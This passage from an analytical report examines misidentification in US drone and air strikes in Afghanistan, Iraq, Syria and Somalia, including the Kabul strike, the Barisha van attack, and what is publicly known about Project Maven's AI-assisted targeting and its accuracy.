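Reporters in Kabul could visit the house and ask who Ahmadi was, which the strike cell could not do. The New York Times compared the official version of his day with security-camera footage and interviewed residents and relatives. It found one dent in a nearby gate and no clear sign of a second explosion, according to The Express Tribune. The Washington Post commissioned a 19-page analysis of the blast from an expert, who thought it highly unlikely that the car had held a substantial amount of explosives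 and suggested that fuel vapour might have ignited. According to Reason's *Military Drone Strike That Killed Afghan Aid Worker, Children*, the findings showed that the damage matched what a Hellfire would do by itself. CNN spoke to two explosives experts and more than two dozen of Ahmadi's relatives, colleagues and neighbours, whose accounts also cast doubt on the Pentagon's.

A week after the newspapers published their investigations, McKenzie admitted that the strike was a mistake and that Ahmadi was unlikely to have had any link to ISIS-K. He said that his investigators had used some of the Times's work. They thought the fireball most probably came from a propane tank behind the car, although they could not rule out a small amount of explosive. The military and the newspapers' experts still disagreed about the second blast, but nobody had found evidence of a bomb.

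The Pentagon released about 25 minutes of drone video in January 2022, after the Times sued for it. A year later, the newspaper published 66 partly redacted pages of CENTCOM's investigation, which the journalist Azmat Khan had obtained through a separate lawsuit (*Khan v. US Department of Defense*, Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press).

Those pages show how early the military learned of civilian deaths. Six of nine witnesses said they heard soon after the strike that it might have killed civilians, one of them after about 20 minutes. Within three hours, analysts believed that three children were dead, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. This undermines the early assurances about casualties, but it doesn't show that anyone yet knew Ahmadi was innocent. McKenzie maintained that he and others still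 thought they had hit a legitimate target and that it took time to gather the facts. Even so, the Pentagon defended the strike for 19 days. Chris Woods, director of Airwars, complained in Time that civilians seemed to get accountability only when major American news organisations investigated.

### The inspector general's review and its critics

Said had 45 days to investigate, and interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken part directly in the strike. His full report is secret, but its one-page summary, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to "execution errors", confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. He found that everyone involved had sincerely believed the car was a threat, and that nobody had broken the law, including the law of war. He also found no negligence or dereliction of duty, according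 to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, and left any discipline to commanders. In December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

He made three main recommendations for urgent strikes in cities. The first was to counter confirmation bias, for instance with a "red team" that argues against the prevailing interpretation of the intelligence. The second was for the strike cell to share its picture of events more widely, both among its members and with people outside. The third was to review how teams check for civilians before firing.

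The first recommendation fits the evidence best. A sceptic assigned to the Corolla might have asked who used the office where it spent much of the day. The answer, an American aid group, would have been hard to reconcile with the belief that the driver was a bomber. Said also disclosed that the Americans never found the Corolla they should have been following, if it existed.

McKenzie and Said disagreed about whether the team had enough time. McKenzie called it "not a rushed strike" because the team had watched the car for eight hours, although he also said there had been no chance to build up a pattern of life. Said thought the period was too short for sound conclusions. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* pointed out this conflict. Someone who had watched Ahmadi for a week might have recognised the trip as his commute.

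Critics objected most to the legal finding. Human Rights Watch, in *US End Impunity Civilian Casualties* (2021), called the Pentagon's summary "characteristically opaque" and saw compelling evidence that the strike team had not taken all feasible precautions. The team's sincerity does not settle whether it met its duty to verify the target. Said called the team's conclusion "not unreasonable" given the information it had, but without the full report, outsiders cannot tell what further checks it could have made before the car might have moved again.

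Steven Kwon, NEI's president, asked how there could be a mistake if "no one acted wrongly". Stephen Kinzer of Brown University told Common Dreams that if the military had followed all its rules and still killed a family, perhaps the rules needed a review. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee and had received information about the strike, said the public findings did not address his serious concerns. Zenko complained that investigators had made the same recommendations after many earlier strikes, while the quality of the underlying intelligence went unexamined in public. The DoD Office of Inspector General's separate *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) is also classified.

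### What is known about AI

No public finding attributes the error even partly to AI, so the Kabul strike is at the first level of the scale. The Pentagon's summary attributes the mistake mainly to how people interpreted intelligence and the car's movements. The full reports are secret, so it is still possible that some software processed the video or the intercepts.

Object detection would have done little to prevent the main mistake, because the analysts misjudged who the driver was and what he was carrying. Software might have helped them notice the child if it had flagged a small figure in the courtyard and someone had read the alert within two minutes, but it would have had the same obstructed view.

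### The killing of Lotfi Hassan Misto

In September 2021 McKenzie warned against judging future drone strikes by this one. He said the military would have more time to study ISIS-K targets in Afghanistan and would probably apply a higher standard than it had in self-defence. A strike in north-west Syria on 3 May 2023 tests that reasoning, because it was a planned counterterrorism operation against a particular man.

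CENTCOM announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader. The same day, the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, published images from the scene and reported that a civilian had died. He was Lotfi Hassan Misto, a farmer whom the missile killed alongside his sheep. Accounts give his age as 56 or 60, and CENTCOM spells his surname Masto.

Officials soon began to back away from the claim. One told the Washington Post that the military was "no longer confident" it had killed a senior al-Qaeda figure. Another accepted that Misto was not the intended target but still believed he belonged to al-Qaeda. Just Security questioned this because a rival group controlled the area and al-Qaeda had not announced the death of a member, as it usually does after such strikes.

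CENTCOM ordered a formal investigation on 6 June, more than a month after the strike. A brigadier general and a team of ten interviewed more than 40 witnesses and sought information from non-governmental organisations. They finished in November, but CENTCOM did not release the result until the following spring. In *May 3, 2023 Investigation Findings* (2024), CENTCOM acknowledged that its forces had misidentified the target and killed Misto instead. It judged the strike lawful and consistent with its own policies, mentioned "several issues that could be improved" without naming them, and kept most of the facts classified. It did not mention AI, so this case is also at the first level.

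Checking whether civilians were present would not have saved Misto, because he was the intended target. The attackers could have found no bystanders and still killed a civilian. Preventing his death required someone to challenge the identification itself. Said's red team was meant to do that, but he had recommended it for urgent strikes in cities, and this strike was neither urgent nor in a city.

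The strike on Misto shows that planned operations can go wrong too, despite McKenzie's distinction, though one case cannot show how often. CENTCOM said that its investigators received training in cognitive bias and red-teaming. It did not say whether the people who chose the target had received such training, how long they had watched Misto, or why they took him for an al-Qaeda leader.

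## What military records from Iraq and Syria show about misidentification

The military investigated the strikes in Uruzgan, Kunduz and Kabul in unusual depth because they became scandals, but so few cases can't show how often armed forces make such mistakes. Routine military records from the air war against Islamic State (ISIS), which a US-led coalition began in Iraq and Syria in 2014, give a broader picture.

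When someone reported that a coalition strike had harmed civilians, military staff wrote a "credibility assessment". They called the report credible if they thought the strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. Azmat Khan, the journalist who obtained the Kabul files, began requesting these assessments in 2017 and later sued for them. The New York Times published hundreds of them from December 2021. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) drew on 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments. They run to more than 5,400 pages and concern strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. Staff had judged 216 of the 1,311 reports credible.

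A typical file combines a narrative of the strike with notes on the video and the crew's chat messages, and censors have blacked out much of it. U.S. Central Command's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report* (2022) covers a 2016 strike against eight armed men in a building. Staff noted that someone had seen several family groups near the target and promised to keep watching. They also marked a child's path on an image. But the forms have no boxes for the causes of a mistake, and the few fields for lessons are mostly empty or censored. Counting causes therefore requires someone to read and classify the narratives, as Khan's team did.

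The Times also sent reporters to the sites of 60 credible incidents in Iraq and Syria and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. At 35 of the 60, they found the exact point of impact and people who had been there. They checked casualties against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records. Khan explained her method in a second article, reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. She arrived unannounced, did not reveal the military's version and avoided leading questions. One man in Mosul told her, unprompted, about a missile that missed an ISIS member in a wheelchair and a second that hit him. His account matched what analysts had seen on video, which had never been described on social media.

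### Four percent or seventeen

Khan found that misidentification played a part in only 4 percent of cases in the military's records. At the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths and injuries. For the military's records, she gives the share of casualties for other causes but not for misidentification.

| Cause | Cases in military records | Casualties in military records | Incidents at sites visited | Casualties at sites visited |
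|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% | – | 17% | nearly a third |
| Failure to detect civilians | a fifth | slightly under a fifth | 37% | nearly three-quarters |
| Civilian entered the area after firing | more than half | 10% | – | – |
| Secondary explosion | – | nearly a third | – | half |

One strike can have several causes, so the columns need not add up to 100 percent.

The gap between 4 and 17 percent is probably due largely to what investigators could see. Video shows a man who walks into view after the crew has fired, so staff can tell that something went wrong. But when analysts mistake a family's house for a headquarters, the video may show no sign of the error, and somebody has to find out who lived there. Across all 1,311 assessments, investigators visited a strike site only once and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. A Central Command spokesman said investigators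 might be unable to do either in hostile territory.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, worked on a 2018 study of civilian deaths for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He told the Times that almost all of his findings were cut from it. In a dissenting footnote, he and a colleague warned that with so few troops on the ground, the military was likely to systematically undercount misidentifications.

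A strike in Mosul in January 2017 shows how misidentification could happen. Planners had prepared an attack on an ISIS "foreign fighter headquarters" and expected no civilian casualties. The attack killed 16 civilians in three family homes and left ISIS buildings down the street untouched. Staff looked at 82 seconds of video from after the strike, saw no dead civilians and rejected the report of civilian deaths. The Pentagon accepted that civilians had died only in September 2020, after years of questions from the Times. The attack was not rushed, and in Khan's sample misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance as in rushed ones.

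The figures also depend on how strikes are classified by cause. In July 2016, US special operations forces bombed three "staging areas" at Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet, believing that ISIS fighters were gathering there for a counterattack. Khan counted more than 120 dead villagers in four houses where people had sheltered from the fighting. The military concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians might have been "intermixed" with fighters, but residents told Khan that ISIS had not been near any of the houses. She treats Tokhar as a failure to detect civilians. If the residents are right, it was also a misidentification, because the attackers mistook civilian shelters for a military position. Counting it as one would greatly increase misidentification's share of the casualties.

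The 17 percent figure is also uncertain. If it refers to the 35 confirmed sites, it represents six strikes, so judging one or two of them differently would change it noticeably. The full set of sites was not a random sample either. Fifty were in Mosul, and reporters could confirm a case only if people who knew about it still lived nearby. The figure is useful as evidence that the military's records understate misidentification, but less useful as an estimate of its true share.

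### Basim Razzo's house

Khan's interest in the files began with Basim Razzo, an account manager at a telecommunications company who lived next door to his brother Mohannad in eastern Mosul. In the early hours of 21 September 2015, a coalition air strike destroyed both houses and killed Razzo's wife Mayada, daughter Tuqa, brother Mohannad and nephew Najib. The coalition thought it had hit a car-bomb factory and posted a video of the strike on YouTube.

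*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) describes the video as silent, black-and-white night-vision footage from an aircraft circling slowly overhead. Two compounds vanish in bursts of black smoke, and nothing moves nearby. The footage was good evidence that the bombs had hit the buildings the crew aimed at, but it contained no evidence that anyone made car bombs there.

Before the strike, the military watched the houses for a total of 95 minutes, spread over several weeks, and staff later wrote in the assessment that "no overtly nefarious activity was observed". But when Razzo or his brother opened the gate to a guest, an analyst judged this consistent with how an ISIS headquarters operated. The apparent absence of women seemed to confirm it, but the women of the family rarely went out because ISIS controlled the city. The analysts had apparently seen the gate, the guest and the men correctly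 but drawn the wrong conclusion, and a sharper picture would not have shown who the guest was. Staff also acknowledged in the assessment that planners might have confused the target with a neighbouring compound.

Dutch F-16s carried out the strike, according to Gulf Today's *Dutch to compensate survivor of 2015 Iraq air strike* (2020). The published accounts do not identify the aircraft that filmed the houses beforehand.

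Coalition staff judged the report of civilian deaths credible in October 2015 and recommended a full investigation, but the coalition left the four deaths out of its public total. A spokesman later blamed "an administrative oversight". When Khan and Gopal asked a year later, a public-affairs officer said the log had nothing for that date. In 2017 the US military offered Razzo $15,000, which he refused as an insult. The Dutch defence minister took four years to acknowledge that the jets were Dutch. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *2020 Dutch ex gratia payment to Iraqi victim of Dutch bombing*, the minister called the strike a mistake but not unlawful. The broadcaster NOS put the Dutch compensation at nearly a million euros.

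### The "unknown heavy object" in Ramadi

On 13 November 2015, operators watching a building in Ramadi saw people they took to be enemy fighters moving between it and a line of trees. One person seemed to be dragging an "unknown heavy object" inside. The aircraft was also needed for other targets, and the operators attacked the building, which they had classed as a "defensive fighting position".

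Analysts at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar later reviewed 17 minutes of grainy pre-strike footage on a 62-inch high-definition television. They concluded that the object was "a person of small stature", a little over half the height of the adult alongside, which is how a child would look next to an adult. They could not determine the child's age or sex.

Unlike the Razzo footage, this video contained the crucial evidence, a child whom people could recognise with a bigger screen and more time. It did not show who the adults were. The operators had identified the position correctly but failed to recognise the child if the adults were ISIS fighters, whereas the whole target was wrong if they were a family. The public accounts do not include the type of aircraft.

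Khan went to Ramadi in 2021 to find out. The military's coordinates were supposed to be accurate to within 100 metres, but the satellite image in the file showed a place about a kilometre away. She searched both areas but found no one who knew of the strike. The military had logged the attack as the sixteenth of 17 around Ramadi that day and counted all 17 as a single "strike", so the coordinates may have belonged to one of the others. Khan wrote in her first article that the child died, but in her second she wrote that she had no way of knowing. Airwars records that Central Command acknowledged killing one civilian in Ramadi on 12 November, which may be the same incident with a different date.

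### Lewis's evidence from Afghanistan

Lewis had earlier studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation with close ties to the US military. In the 2018 footnote, he and his colleague cited research that put misidentification among the two leading causes of civilian casualties in American operations. This is only a ranking and gives no percentage, but it is hard to reconcile with the 4 percent in the records from Iraq and Syria.

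Lewis also compared drones with crewed aircraft, using classified data on air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Common Dreams reported in 2013 that drone strikes were "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause civilian casualties per engagement. The finding contradicted President Obama, who had recently argued that conventional air power was less precise than drones and likely to kill more civilians.

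The comparison has a weakness, which came up in a discussion on the blog Duck of Minerva. Crewed aircraft may often have been supporting troops already in a fight, while drones carried out "signature strikes", attacks on unidentified people whose behaviour seemed to match that of militants. If so, part of the difference came from the missions rather than the aircraft. The ratio also covers every kind of civilian casualty, so it does not show that drone crews misidentified people ten times as often. It still gives some reason to doubt that an aircraft's ability to watch for hours is enough to protect civilians.

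In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a later study of several thousand incidents, Lewis and Ilachinski pointed out that a precision weapon doesn't protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for the target. They suggested several uses of AI that might help. One is software that warns a crew when people enter the area around a target. Such entries are the most common problem in the military's records, but they account for only a tenth of the casualties it acknowledges. Another use would be to warn operators that they had lost a suspect's vehicle and started following a civilian's, which is a different form of misidentification from the one that killed Razzo's family.

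### Why there is no error rate from before AI

To tell whether AI has made targeting more accurate, one would want to know how often armed forces chose the wrong target without it. Khan's percentages don't give this rate, because they cover only incidents in which someone had reported harm to civilians. They leave out the thousands of strikes that drew no such report, whether or not the target was right. Her 17 percent therefore can't be compared with an AI system's error rate to judge which is more accurate.

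Khan and Gopal surveyed every air strike they could identify in three ISIS-held areas of northern Iraq, 103 in all. One in five had killed a civilian, compared with one in 157 by the coalition's figures for Iraq. For about half of the strikes that killed civilians, or roughly one in ten of all the strikes surveyed, they could find no ISIS target nearby.

Not all of these strikes were misidentifications. Near Qaiyara, a local official saw an ISIS mortar under some trees and passed on its position. By the time the coalition acted, the fighters had moved it, and the strike killed five members of a family. The Iraqi air force may also have carried out some of the strikes. Coalition analysts could match only 30 of the 103 sites to a logged strike within 50 metres, although one in five of those 30 had also killed civilians.

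The coalition's strike logs were unreliable. Its analysts thought it unlikely that coalition aircraft had bombed Qaiyara's water plant because the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away, but the coalition had posted a video of a direct hit on the plant. More than half of the reports deemed not credible were rejected because staff found either no matching strike or too many. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that nobody died. Even in cases the military accepted, excluding those that began with outside investigations on the ground, the Times found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged.

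The files also contain little information about software. Airwars researchers have read hundreds of them, and the group's *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the assessors have not examined the technology used to select targets. The Mosul and Ramadi strikes took place in 2015, two years before Project Maven began, and nobody has produced evidence of AI in either, so both are at the first level of the scale. The assessments of strikes in the archive's last months, when Maven was under way, do not show whether an analyst or a program spotted the target first.

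## Project Maven and the strikes at Barisha in 2019 and in western Iraq in 2024

Project Maven began in April 2017, and by the end of that year the US military was trying out its software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia. Two later strikes are prominent in the debate over whether AI has already contributed to civilian deaths. In October 2019, US aircraft fired on a van near the Syrian village of Barisha, killing two men and maiming a third. In February 2024, a US strike in western Iraq killed a 20-year-old student. The evidence that Maven was involved is much stronger for the Barisha strike than for the one in Iraq.

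### From drone footage to a box on a screen

The Pentagon had far more drone video than people to watch it, and those people missed a lot. It publicly presented Maven as a way to sort through the footage. But Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (2026), an excerpt from her book *Project Maven*, that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, always intended to use AI to target people and objects.

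To build the software, people mark the objects in old footage and label each one, for example as "person" or "vehicle". Engineers then train a computer-vision model on the labelled frames until it can mark similar objects in new footage. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, reports that Maven's first models learned from thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia (Shabibi, 2026).

The model processes the video one frame at a time and draws a marker over each object it recognises in the analyst's live picture. To act on a detection, someone also needs to know where the object is. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes an early pairing with Minotaur, a program that put a detected object's coordinates on a map.

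The first version of Maven annoyed its users. In an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that the model might recognise an object in one frame and miss it in the next, so the markers flickered. It also marked everything it could, whether or not anyone cared. The shape of the marker mattered too, because a solid blob could hide whatever a man was carrying on his shoulder, while an outlined box left it visible.

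Special operations troops in Somalia disconnected the software. Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the software. The breakthrough came during a live raid, when it marked a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

### What the Maven Smart System adds

People often say "Maven" when they mean the Maven Smart System rather than the original software, which finds objects in images. The Smart System, built mainly by Palantir after Google left the project, is the platform on which staff view those detections alongside other intelligence and decide what to do about them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how the platform works.

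A possible target appears on the user's screen inside a yellow box. The user can check the label and compare the location with data from other sources, such as radar or intercepted signals. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. When the user selects the target, the software lists the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, ranked by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then choose one, order the strike and watch the result, all on the same platform. A Pentagon official said staff previously had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

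The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina, began testing the Project Maven platform in 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which reprints the opening of a Bloomberg feature, describes an exercise that summer. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a target. Soldiers agreed that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

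Palantir has since added large language models, which can answer questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. In November 2024, after both strikes, it announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. The US military used the platform with Claude in its 2026 war against Iran.

A person still makes the final decision to attack, but people do less of the work before it. Developers of the Smart System told Manson that humans were involved at six points in the decision cycle. Computers were taking over at three of them, and at one a human was becoming a supervisor. One officer described agreeing with the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept" (Kraus 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book). CSIS argues that the platform can speed up decisions without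 any loss of rigour. It cites an exercise series in which about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000, but its figures measure output and don't show how often either group was wrong.

### How accurate is Maven?

"Accuracy" can mean at least two things. Suppose there are 100 tanks in an area, and the software finds 60 of them but also labels 140 lorries as tanks. It has found 60 percent of the tanks, but only 30 percent of its "tank" labels are right. Its mistakes endanger both soldiers, who may face the tanks it missed, and the drivers of the lorries it mislabelled.

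The earliest published figures come from a trial in the Middle East in December 2017, using video from a small ScanEagle drone. The software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and about 80 percent after updates over the following week or so, according to a Defense One report republished by UAS Vision. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's detections were incorrect in the early Somalia deployment. Manson's book also puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions.

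In February 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon figures comparing Maven with human analysts at recognising military objects such as tanks. The analysts were right 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, falling to under 30 percent in poor conditions. Recognising a tank is easier in one important respect than most of the decisions in the strikes on civilians described so far, because a tank, unlike a van, is a military object whoever is driving it.

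Since then, officials have talked more about speed than accuracy. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven in 2022, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. If 1 percent of targets were mistakes, going from 100 targets a day to 5,000 would increase the number of mistakes from one a day to 50. To keep it at one, the error rate would have to fall by 98 percent.

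### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special operations forces raided a compound near Barisha where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS, was hiding. Baghdadi blew himself up. A few hundred metres away, Barakat Ahmad Barakat was on his way home in a van with two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat, then 35, later said they had finished a day's work at an olive press and that the shortest route to his village ran through Barisha.

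NPR sued the Pentagon for its file on the incident and obtained a redacted copy, which *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) uses to reconstruct the attack. At the start of the operation, US forces fired two volleys near the village to keep civilians indoors. Barakat said he and his friends saw no such warning. At 23:26 troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just engaged fighters. The van turned towards Baghdadi's compound, with American soldiers 344 metres ahead of it on the road.

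The troops watched the van drive 165 metres and did nothing to turn it back. At 23:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit it as it kept moving. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The men got out and fled, and US forces fired at them again. Both Qurmos died. Barakat lost his right hand and later had part of that arm amputated, and his left hand was badly injured.

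The public did not know that AI was involved in the attack until Manson's book came out in 2026. According to Shabibi, most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

Barisha is at the third level of the scale because an informed account connects a detection to this particular van and people then decided to attack it. But the connection depends on Manson's reporting. NPR's account of the Pentagon file doesn't mention Maven and describes troops watching the van from the junction onwards. Both accounts can be true if the software detected the van first and the troops then followed it. The published accounts don't give the time of the detection, so it is hard to tell whether the soldiers would soon have noticed the van anyway.

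### Detecting a vehicle and judging it hostile

If Manson's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. The detection did not show who was inside or why they were driving towards the compound. People had to work that out, and in about a minute they decided that the men were a threat.

Maven may still have contributed to the deaths by drawing attention to a van that might otherwise have passed unnoticed. It could equally have given the troops more time to stop the van safely. At 15 miles an hour, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres over which they watched it. They could have used that time to give a warning the driver had a chance to obey, although they may have had little idea how to do so without using weapons.

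The military does not accept that the men were civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said a few days later that the van "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed". In its June 2020 assessment, the military concluded that the men were a threat because they had ignored warning fire. It treated them as enemy fighters and judged the report of civilian casualties not credible.

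The evidence that the van carried a bomb is weak, although soldiers in the middle of a raid on the leader of ISIS had good reason to fear that an approaching vehicle might. A pilot reported secondary explosions and took them as a sign of weapons on board, much as the military did after the Kabul strike. Reviewers could not determine what the explosion was, and NPR found no indication that investigators had visited the site. An American official had also cited initial reports that someone in the van had fired on the helicopters, but another official wrote in a 2020 email that there had been no shooting from the van.

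The analyst who summarised the case seems to have noticed the gap and recommended a top-secret annex explaining why the men counted as enemy fighters, "if the existing intelligence so supports". Central Command told NPR in 2023 that it had no record of anyone producing one.

The reviewers questioned the survivor's account but apparently never contacted him. They also objected that photographs of the burnt-out van lacked metadata, the data stored in an image file that records when and where it was taken. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of Airwars, points out that WhatsApp and Facebook strip this data automatically. Airwars looked through 93 earlier requests for information from military reviewers and found none for metadata.

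However, NPR (2020) reported that autopsies attributed the cousins' deaths to shrapnel, and that a former Pentagon official assessed the fragments as coming from rockets used by US helicopters. These findings help establish who killed the men, but not who the men were. Receipts held by the Zomia Center, a non-profit that helps victims of military strikes, are better evidence on that point. They show that Barakat was transporting olives to a press in the days before the attack.

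Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who worked on the 2018 study of civilian deaths, told NPR he would call the attack a misidentification. That is the likelier explanation on the public evidence, since the only information the military has published to suggest the men were fighters is how the van moved that night. The Pentagon reopened the case after NPR's investigation but has never released the result.

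### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets at seven sites in Iraq and Syria, in retaliation for a drone attack that killed three American service members in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven had helped narrow down the targets. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* called this the strongest known confirmation that the US military was using computer vision to find targets it then attacked.

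Moore also said that Central Command used the software to find potential targets but not to verify them or fire weapons, and that a person checked every step that involved AI. Moore added that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". That may be true when the software has labelled a rock as a rocket launcher, but it is less reassuring when the software has correctly labelled a vehicle and a person must still work out whose it is or who is standing next to it.

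The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars and The Independent identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a construction student. His family received a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025 and signed by the Air Force's chief of staff. The letter did not explain how he died, and his brother Anmar said the family received no compensation from the United States.

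When Airwars asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson later said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described.

Airwars treats these answers as an apparent contradiction. They are compatible if "no indication" only means that investigators came across nothing about AI, but then the first answer is weak evidence that AI wasn't used. If staff can't match the strike to Moore's list, they can't use the investigation to rule Maven out. A thorough inquiry into one man's death should also have established whether he died in a major operation that the United States had publicly announced.

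Airwars presented the case as possibly the first in which the US military had acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. The caution is warranted because, even if this strike was one of the 85, Moore said only that Maven had helped to narrow down the targets as a group. Analysts might have found this one by other means, or known about it for years. Airwars mentions that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30 percent in desert like that of western Iraq, but nobody has presented a Maven detection from this strike that could have been wrong. The case therefore belongs at the second level, where AI was used in the campaign but no public evidence connects it to the specific target.

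It is also unclear whether anyone misidentified al-Rawi. His brother said the strike hit a parked car a few metres from where al-Rawi was standing. If the car was the intended target and had a military use, the identification may have been correct and al-Rawi was a bystander. If the attackers mistook an ordinary car for a military one, he died because of that mistake. The weapon could also have missed something else nearby. The military has not said publicly what it was aiming at. The brother's account best fits the possibility that al-Rawi was a bystander, in which case a more accurate detector would not have saved him unless it had also alerted someone to his presence.

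### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases can't show whether Maven has made strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept tried to answer that question for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. The Intercept's version is Shabibi (2026), *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

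| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but a large increase was likely anyway because there were many more strikes. Before Maven, there were 0.39 civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths can therefore be attributed to the greater number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher average number of deaths per strike.

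The change in how often strikes harmed civilians could also be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

Looser rules are an obvious explanation, besides AI, for the greater number of strikes. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted the Obama administration's stricter rules there. Those rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

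The timing of the strikes suggests that their number depended much more on who was president than on what software was available. Figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, now on the Airwars site, show that strikes in Yemen and Somalia more than tripled in Trump's first year in office, and almost all of that year came before Maven could have had any effect. Common Dreams counts 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019 alone, but only 51 in President Biden's four years, when Maven was spreading through the US military. Under Trump again, there were at least 104 in the first eleven months of 2026, according to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

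The software's early problems make a large effect in Somalia even less likely. If operators disconnected it soon after it arrived, it can't have influenced the strikes they carried out without it. The before-and-after comparison can't account for this, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

Maven could still have added to the number of strikes, because one of its purposes was to find more targets faster and the rules had been relaxed. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration with military units, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that the risks of getting things wrong there "weren't as high". That may have been true for the people testing the software, but Somali civilians faced the same risk as anyone else under a drone.

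Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and says AI's role is close to impossible to establish from the available records. The analysis undermines the claim that Maven's arrival made strikes in Somalia safer for civilians, because the figures show no sign that it did, but it is much weaker evidence that Maven made strikes more dangerous. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that did not, under the same rules. Outsiders can't do this, and even the basic trend has become harder to follow since US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

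### The case for Maven

Supporters of Maven argue that people already make terrible mistakes and that software could prevent some of them. Cukor wanted US forces to kill fewer civilians, allies and American troops by accident. He thought that humans get tired and work inefficiently, and that AI would help them see more of the battlefield. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

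Supporters' best evidence that AI can save lives is its detection of the person in the bushes. Software that can find a hidden fighter might also find civilians near a target, and it can keep watching a feed after an analyst's attention has wandered. Kraus thinks this answers a Google engineer's complaint that people who say AI will save lives never specify how. But the software has to be built and used for that purpose, and at Barisha, according to Manson, the same ability led to an attack.

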